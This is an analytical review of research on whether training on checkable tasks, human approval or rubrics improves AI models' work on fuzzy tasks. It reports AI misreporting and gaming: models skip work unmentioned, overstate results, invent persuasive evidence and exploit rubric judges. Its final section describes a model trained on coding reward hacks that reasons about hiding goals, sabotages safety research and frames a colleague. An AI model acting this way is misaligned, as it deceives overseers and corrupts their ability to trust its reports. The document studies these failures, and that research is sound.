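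Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index. For each test, they divide the gain by the base model's score, then average these relative gains over a group of tests. The transferability index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks)/(average relative gain on mathematics).

For reinforcement learning, the index on non-reasoning tasks was 29.3, but almost nine-tenths of that came from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Accuracy on CoQA rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which is a very large relative gain because the starting score was so low. The relative gain in following instructions was about 1%.

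More importantly, none of the "non-reasoning" tasks was fuzzy. The other three tested whether the model could follow instructions that a program can check, spot invented facts, and answer common-sense questions about time, and all four have answer keys. The results are consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that RLVR on mathematics can help with other tasks with checkable answers. But none of the tasks tested conversation, so the results are not evidence against the gap that Yin and colleagues found there.

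Instruction-following results also complicate the claim that chat training is nearly as good as RLVR for checkable tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that reward-model training made models worse at IFEval, which includes instructions such as avoiding commas. One Llama model fell from 72.3% to 57.1%. They think their reward model was bad at detecting whether responses obeyed such rules. Jiang and colleagues used a newer Skywork reward model and found no such decline in a Qwen model that already followed instructions (54.9% before and 55.3% after). So chat training may preserve only the checkable abilities that its reward model can detect.

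### RLVR on human judgements

So far, the verifier has checked mathematics or facts, but a developer could also apply RLVR directly to a fuzzy task by treating people's judgements as the answer key. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, using four yes/no tasks from Netflix. Models judged whether a user's query broke guidelines on sensitive content, whether a generated reply did, whether a reply's text suited the query, and whether its recommended title did. Netflix's annotators supplied the labels.

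Dong and colleagues first tested whether reasoning helped without further training. A leading general-purpose model scored a macro-F1 of 0.901 on sensitive queries when it answered directly and 0.887 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also slightly lowered its scores on two of the other three tasks. The researchers then trained two smaller models by RLVR, with a reward of 1 for matching the annotators' label.

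| Macro-F1, before → after RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive query | 0.805 → 0.749 | 0.724 → 0.765 |
| Sensitive reply | 0.520 → 0.493 | 0.646 → 0.672 |
| Quality of reply text | 0.512 → 0.558 | 0.465 → 0.490 |
| Quality of recommended title | 0.539 → 0.519 | 0.518 → 0.535 |

RLVR made Qwen worse on three of the four tasks and Mistral better on all four. Dong and colleagues argue that Qwen's heavy training in mathematics gave it a rigid style of reasoning that doesn't suit human judgements. They may be right, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Yin and colleagues' results are some evidence against this explanation, since RLVR on mathematics improved their Qwen models' conversation.

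A simpler explanation may be that the reward counted correct labels, whereas macro-F1 gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" verdicts however common each is. If most queries are harmless, a model can earn more reward by calling more of them harmless while its macro-F1 falls. The labels seem to be unbalanced, because Dong and colleagues' best model on sensitive queries had 90.6% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.851. Several scores in the table are also close to 0.5, about what guessing would achieve, so changes in them are weak evidence of how good a model's judgement is.

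Qwen also reasoned less as training went on, and its responses to sensitive queries shrank from about 300 tokens to 170, which Dong and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". Rewarding length alone produced gibberish up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and penalizing short responses produced filler. A length bonus worked when it was given only to responses that had the right label and were under 1,000 tokens. A correct response of 900 tokens received a reward of 1.18 instead of 1. This raised macro-F1 to 0.851 on sensitive queries and 0.572 on recommended titles, both above their starting scores.

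RLVR can thus improve a model's agreement with human labels, at least with a carefully designed reward. But the labels reflect how Netflix applies its own guidelines. When Dong and colleagues had a leading model adopt 1,500 personas, its macro-F1 on one of the sensitivity tasks ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. Some personas may have reasoned badly, while others may have had a different idea of what is offensive, but a score based on one company's labels counts both as errors.

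The evidence on whether reasoning helps with fuzzy tasks also varies by task. Reasoning mostly hurt the leading models' yes/no judgements at Netflix, but it helped Bhaskar and colleagues' models write better chat responses. One Llama model trained to reason before responding scored 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.6% for a version trained the same way without reasoning. These results fit Leike's guess that fuzzy tasks with labels benefit least from reasoning. A yes/no verdict on a reply to the woman may gain little from long deliberation, while writing the reply involves planning what to cover and noticing what she left out.

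## Frontier models on work that no automatic test can score

Leading models are far larger than those in the controlled comparison of rewards and have had much more training on checkable tasks. Since 2025, several groups have asked experts to judge these models' work on tasks that no program can score. These studies measure capability, so a poor result doesn't mean a model is misaligned. They are relevant to alignment only because alignment methods raise the same question of whether gains on automatically scored tasks carry over to other tasks.

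### Code that passes its tests

Programming is convenient to study because researchers can score the same work in two ways. A computer can run test cases on new code, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a software project, can decide whether to accept it. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, well documented and consistent with the rest of the project, which test cases usually don't measure.

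METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared automatic test results with human review of code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the model 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was fit to merge without changes.

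Four of those 15 passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests missed. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable.

The sample was small and the reviewers weren't maintainers. The study tried to measure what tests miss, but METR had to choose tasks that already had good tests, and it warns that such tasks may be more clearly specified than most.

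In a larger follow-up in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects to review solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. They reviewed 296 solutions that five AI models had written to 95 problems, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

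The 68% also shows how fuzzy the maintainers' standard is, because they rejected about a third of the code that the same projects had once accepted.

METR's evidence about the rate of improvement is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

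The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models were also improving by the maintainers' standard. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected solutions passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

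### Rating philosophical arguments

A philosophical argument has no minimum test comparable to checking that code runs. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well models judge such arguments. They focused on questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but that people can still make progress on by considering arguments. They asked models how good a particular objection to a particular text is, because they thought people could agree on that more easily than on, say, whether utilitarianism is true.

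The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target was and how well the attack succeeded, and then gave it an overall score.

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, presumably because the premise only reports a belief, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters preferred a critique that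 found the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones.

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues take every pair of critiques of the same position and check whether the model ranks them in the same order as Cooper did. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are Cooper's overall scores for the two critiques, the loss for a position is

loss = (1/number of pairs) Σ |*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ|, summed over the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

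Confusing a terrible critique with an excellent one therefore carries a much larger penalty than confusing two similar ones. The final figure is an average over 255 positions, with a margin of error of about 0.02.

| Judge | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
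| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

Random guessing gets about half of the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5's loss means it got roughly 23% wrong, weighting each comparison by the difference in Cooper's scores. Models clearly improved at this while developers were greatly expanding training on mathematics and code.

The models also changed in many other ways over those years, so Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without "thinking", the long written reasoning that developers train mainly on checkable problems. Thinking reduced the loss in six of ten pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, with an average reduction of about 0.001. Their best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't generalize to conceptual questions. The result also fits Leike's view that labelled fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning.

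However, this is weaker evidence about training than it seems. In six of the pairs, the same model answered with thinking on and then off. Any effect of its mathematics training on its general judgement would be present both times, so the comparison couldn't detect it. The other four pairs were separately trained models, and the thinking versions did better by about 0.003 on average, also well within the margin of error.

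The improvement between generations may be partly superficial. Model-written critiques were mostly weak and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well by recognizing the differences in style.

### METR's 2026 results

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's results for current models on tasks with and without checkable answers. For tasks with checkable answers, METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people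 METR tested.

Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but their results there are much less impressive. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task probably used Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which METR (2026) had included among five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If the people were the dataset's own raters, they may have done better partly because they had discussed with one another what the ratings mean.

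The evaluation designs have still improved. METR rates some newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. For example, a design could be competent but add nothing for researchers who already have better ideas. It is also unclear whether improving by one grade in a year is fast or slow compared with a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

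METR (2026) saw a similar contrast within a single model in June. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. This may be because checkable tasks come with a measure of success already chosen, so training on them gives a model little practice in choosing one.

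By November there was an even stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. But neither a faster training run nor a higher time horizon shows whether the model has become better at deciding which experiment to run.

### Research inside the companies

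AI companies can also observe how models perform on their employees' real work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

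Those last two figures don't match the division between checkable and fuzzy tasks. Engineers can test serving code for speed and correct output, while noticing that a training run is going wrong seems to require more judgement. Something else must make the serving code hard, perhaps the size of the existing system or how much an agent has to know about it. Models may therefore do worse on real work than on benchmarks for reasons other than how easily the work can be checked.

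*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research, and that the discrepancy is growing. These results are a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, but only part of the 33-fold difference is likely to come from the lack of an automatic score, because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from models' scores on a different index and the companies' tasks are messier in many ways.

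### Whether the gap will close

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that he expected broad training on mostly verifiable tasks to generalize to other work. In June, the philosopher Toby Ord was less optimistic. He thought that some ability transfers but that performance plateaus at a lower level on work that is hard to verify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

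Amodei and Ord would both expect a gap for now, so the present one doesn't show which of them is right. METR suggested in 2025 that the softer qualities of code might be improving about as fast as its core function but lagging behind. Even a widening gap wouldn't settle the question, because a constant lag can produce one. Suppose that models score 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% on automatic tests in four successive years, while experts give them 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The gap grows from 10 points to 30 and then shrinks to 20, even though the experts' scores stay one year behind the test scores throughout.

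Tracking the delay between automatic scores and experts' scores would be more informative. If experts' scores keep reaching each level within about a year of the automatic scores, that favors Amodei, whereas a stall while the automatic scores keep rising favors Ord. The better grades for evaluation design in METR's latest study are some evidence against a plateau at last year's level, but they don't rule out a slightly higher one.

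Better expert ratings would not prove Amodei right about the cause either, because developers also train models on human preferences and other judgements of quality. A model might design better evaluations because its developers trained it on similar work. A company could test the claim by training two copies of a leading model identically, except for giving one much more practice on checkable tasks, and then asking experts to judge both copies' open-ended work without knowing which was which. Yin and colleagues ran a similar test on conversation, using small models and AI judges.

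All of this assumes that the experts can tell whether the work is good. Ryan Greenblatt questions this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay based mostly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making their work *seem* good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. When asked to reproduce a published experiment and try some extensions, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't.

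Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. Some runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less than honest ones but looked better to the reviewer. Greenblatt suspects the main cause of this behavior is training on hard-to-check tasks with poor grading, which rewarded apparent success. Unlike the other evidence here, this is directly about alignment, because a lack of skill can't fully explain why a model that can report that its work is incomplete doesn't do so unprompted.

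It is also one person's experience. Greenblatt often gave the models very difficult projects to do alone, which he acknowledges probably made the problems more common. Anthropic has released several stronger models since. In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on work where human experts often disagree and where checking the work may be little easier than doing it.

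Researchers could test this by having experts grade the same work twice, once after a quick reading and again after several days of checking. If the first grade rises faster than the second from one model to the next, Greenblatt is right. METR's study of maintainers allows a rough version of this comparison, with automatic tests as the quick check. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more solutions passed the tests, but maintainers also found more solutions that passed without properly solving the problem. METR describes no such increase for the next two Claude models. The researchers who graded evaluation designs found none of them useful, so they were evidently hard to impress, but a model trained on their grades might learn how to do it.

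## Rewarding fuzzy work directly: human approval and written rubrics

Developers can reward fuzzy work directly, using either people's approval of the results or a written list of criteria, called a rubric. It then matters less whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to fuzzy work, but success depends on whether the approval or the rubric tracks the quality of the work.

### Approval without accuracy

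*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model better or only more convincing. The tasks were programming problems and two-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, all with known answers. For each reading question, the model chose an answer and argued for it. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators judging programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

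The team tried two reward models for reading. A general one was trained on chatbot users' preferences, and a task-specific one on people's judgements of similar arguments. In programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF (%) | Wrong answers approved, before → after (%) |
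|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators' accuracy on these questions hardly changed. With the general reward model, it was about 52% before training and about 50% after. With the task-specific one, it was below chance after training. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

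More recent work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only a few hundred tokens of it, which in 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

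Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The original team defended withholding the passage as realistic, since people with limited time can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues seem right that the published effect is weak evidence about RLHF when the grader can see the passage. But graders normally lack the deciding information when they judge personal advice, such as advice about a user's brother, even though this looks like a flaw in a reading test.

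Both teams also needed the answer key. Without it, Wen and colleagues would have seen approval rise and concluded that the model had improved, and Chandna and colleagues couldn't have shown that their repairs worked.

### From criteria to a reward

A rubric makes the standard explicit instead of leaving it to evaluators' impressions. Training with one usually works like this:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for one particular request and gives each a weight.
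2. For each of the model's responses, often 16 per request, a judge (usually another language model) marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0).
3. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight: *r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *c*ⱼ is the judge's mark.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the final answer matches the key.

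Suppose a rubric for the woman's question has four criteria. The weights below for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A: talk to him first | Reply B: report him now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that penalties are often lower for people who come forward | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises her to talk to her brother before contacting the tax office | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
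| Acknowledges that the decision is painful | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids false statements about the law | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 |

The training algorithm compares replies to the same request, so criteria that every reply meets have no effect on training. Here, training favors reply A entirely because of the criterion about talking to her brother, even though that criterion carries only a quarter of the weight.

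### Gains in medicine, science and research writing

Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Their main medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations with physician-written grading criteria. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than models trained on 1-to-10 ratings from a judge without a rubric. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was 7%. GPQA has an answer key, so a lenient judge can't explain that gain.

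In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of adding up weights. A smaller experiment with this version varied what the judge was given during training, then tested the model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers unaided, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and 32.0% when the judge had a rubric that a language model wrote without seeing the reference answer. A rubric based on the reference answer raised the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics.

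The choice of judge matters too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five judges and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving confident verdicts more weight and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge alone on both HealthBench and GPQA. However, leaving out those responses means training on the clearer cases of a fuzzy task.

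*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) provides the best evidence from human graders. Goel, Hazra and colleagues had a language model extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model judged the plans. It could see the rubric, which made judging a plan easier than writing one.

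Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time (±5.3 points), and training raised the average rating from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts favored the trained model's plans for soundness and for meeting the stated requirements, but preferred them for feasibility only 36% of the time. The gains also seemed to carry over between fields. Training on medical papers improved machine learning plans by 15% in relative terms, although AI judges graded those plans.

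*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes using rubrics to train a model to write research reports. People preferred the trained model's reports to those of the closest comparable model in 12 of 30 pairs, and the other 18 were ties or losses. The difference is too small to rule out luck.

### When training and test share an origin

A score can rise because the work improved or because the judge overrates it more than before:

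measured gain = real gain + change in the judge's overrating.

If a study uses the same judge for training and testing, its result still includes the second term. For example, *Rubricon* (2026) reports better HealthBench scores after training on automatically generated rubrics. Physicians wrote the test criteria, but the same Gemini model judged the responses in both training and testing.

Human graders don't solve the problem if they use the training rubric. The developers of an AI audiologist improved it using scores on a 21-item rubric. Human raters, who didn't know which answers came from the AI, then used the same 21 items to compare it with human audiologists. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) acknowledges that blinding the raters doesn't remove the circularity, because some of the system's rules correspond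 directly to rubric items. If the rubric leaves out something patients need, neither the training nor the test will reveal it.

| Study | Source of training criteria | Training judge | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Language models, using reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | Physicians' criteria, judged by GPT-4o-mini; answer key for GPQA |
| Goel and colleagues | Language model, using published papers | Copy of the starting model | Experts' own preferences |
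| *Rubricon* | Automatic generator | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Physicians' criteria, same judge |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Automatic generator | Qwen3.5-35B | Separate criteria and judges, plus a small human comparison |
| AI audiologist | 21-item rubric | Automated evaluator | Human raters with the same rubric |

Judge models can also favor their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this first on code, where unit tests showed which criteria each solution met. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion on its own code as on code from unrelated models, although it judged 97% of all criteria correctly. On HealthBench, GPT-5 favored itself by about 4 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model did so by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no such bias.

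On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts for this part, so they compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. This comparison can't detect a bias that all five share. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) warns about this problem and proposes testing a rubric by having a model imitate several known kinds of behavior and checking whether the rubric ranks them in the expected order.

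### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

An independent judge can show how much of a gain is spurious. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the responses using the same rubrics.

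The researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check were rejected by all three outside judges. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Models two and four times larger exploited the weak judge just as much.

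The judges made ordinary errors. For example, if a criterion required a reply to both name a drug's side effects and say when to call a doctor, a judge might accept a reply that did only one. Judges also gave credit for claims that a reply only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic. The two training judges made these kinds of errors in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

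Even with the stronger judge, medical training produced responses that the three outside models rated better on the rubric but worse overall. They preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

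Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics themselves are a likely cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving things out. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than to list every way it could go wrong. Training made the medical responses nearly three times as long.

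However, the judges in the comparison without the rubric were told to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate response to a long one with several errors. This biases the comparison against long answers, and no people made the same comparison, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The drop in factual correctness would still matter under almost any instructions.

This also complicates the HealthBench results. The model trained with the stronger judge improved on HealthBench too, even though a different model did the grading. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward including something. Using physicians' criteria and a new judge makes a test more independent, but a model that has learned to cover more points will do well on any checklist of this kind. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words for this reason, yet their experts still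 found the trained model's plans more complicated.

Researchers are working on ways to detect and reduce reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts exploiting them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hiding a random selection of criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how likely the model was to write rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap between the two likelihoods stopped closing at about the point where the outside judges' quality ratings peaked.

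These methods mostly address a judge's mistakes or flaws in a rubric's wording, and they can't supply a criterion that nobody thought of. Goel and colleagues caught their own model's over-optimization only because evaluations by a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped showing improvement while the training judge's scores kept rising. They point out that developers of the most capable models won't have a stronger model to check with and would need human experts.

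### Agreement with independent experts

Experts and AI judges often agree on whether work meets a rubric, but the level of agreement varies widely. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In Goel and colleagues' study, kappa between a panel of leading models and the human experts was only 0.30. The experts had judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, but agreement on what a plan needs doesn't guarantee agreement on whether a given plan has it.

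Agreement can be much better when the criteria are more concrete. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 with six clinical experts on questions to a personal health assistant. Kappa was 1.00 for questions about the user's health data but 0.66 for explanations. *BLUEX v2* (2026) reports about 0.69 on written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, although one model wrote the rubrics, judged the answers and was among the models tested. The rubrics were based on official expected answers, which probably limited the bias from this overlap.

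Physicians also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines verdicts by 186 physicians and finds disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians deciding at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.4 or a little under. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether a response should have asked for more context, which a good adviser would also have to decide about the woman's message.

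Total scores can look more reliable than the scores on individual criteria that make them up. In *iRULER* (2026), a model's total scores for essays agreed closely with those of two writing tutors (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its scores on individual criteria agreed less well (0.53 to 0.73). Errors on separate criteria partly cancel in the total when the writers don't know about the grader's errors. But a model trained on these scores can learn to repeatedly trigger the errors that raise its score.

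It is also unclear how much the choice of criteria matters. Language models tend to miss criteria that experts care about. On chat requests, two earlier rubric generators recovered only 25–29% of the experts' criteria, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). Training a newer generator to predict people's preferences moved its criteria further from the experts' but hardly changed how often it picked the preferred response. Perhaps many different lists of criteria can be used to distinguish good responses from bad ones. Models trained on different lists may still behave differently, because each list leaves different things out.

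### Facts, values and who wrote the list

Some rubric criteria state facts. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes rubrics for financial research that include the figure a correct answer should give. Across three benchmarks, these rubrics matched between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, including the figures. If a rubric gives the wrong revenue for a company, an analyst can look up the correct number.

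Nobody can look up whether the woman should talk to her brother first. Suppose the criterion had instead been "advises her to report him without warning him". The two rewards would swap, giving reply B 1.00 and reply A 0.76, and training would push the model the other way. A judge could apply either version with perfect accuracy, so high agreement on whether a reply meets such a criterion is no evidence that the criterion is right.

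Many of MoReBench's criteria avoid taking sides by rewarding a reply for mentioning relevant considerations. But Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on such criteria may learn to mention everything.

Medical rubrics contain value judgements too. Physicians disagreed about criteria on emergency referrals in 26% of cases. Some of that disagreement must come from different readings of the response or different medical opinions, but it also depends on how each physician weighs a missed emergency against many needless trips to hospital. Patients might weigh these differently.

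It therefore matters who wrote the criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, while language models wrote those used in Gunjal and colleagues' training, based on reference answers that often came from other models or unnamed sources. Only 377 of the 20,166 medical prompts in that training (1.9%) were about ethics, so its gains are weak evidence that the method works on contested questions.

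Goel and colleagues left judgements of novelty and value to the researchers using the system, who state their aims and constraints in the request. Similarly, if the woman said that she wouldn't do anything that might send her brother to prison, a rubric could check whether the reply respected that. This would help less if she were asking because she hadn't decided how much her loyalty to him should count. But she could still read the rubric and object to the line about talking to him first, which she couldn't do if a reward model had learned the same preference.

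## Reward hacking learned in coding tasks and behaviour elsewhere

A method can also make a model's behaviour worse on untested tasks. A model that learns to cheat on checkable tasks may behave worse on unrelated ones, and safety training may correct the bad behaviour only where developers test for it.

Researchers call the wider effect *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original example, in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

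### Cheating in Anthropic's coding environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether ordinary reward hacking could have this effect. They showed a pretrained Anthropic model some ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by putting hints in its prompt. As expected, the model learned to cheat when they then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the cheats would earn the reward.

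The model also became misaligned on tests unrelated to coding. Some covered its goals and values, and in another it worked as a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding harmful ones in about half of its responses. It also tried to sabotage an AI safety research project 12% of the time when asked to work on the code, although nobody had trained it to sabotage work or hide its goals.

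The team then applied standard RLHF safety training on chat prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task. Someone who ran only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had removed all the misalignment.

The chat tests were misleading because they resembled the safety training. This is task selection bias, but it didn't arise from fuzziness, since whether a model framed a colleague is a fairly clear-cut question. Developers can easily repeat the mistake if they draw their training prompts and tests from the same kind of use.

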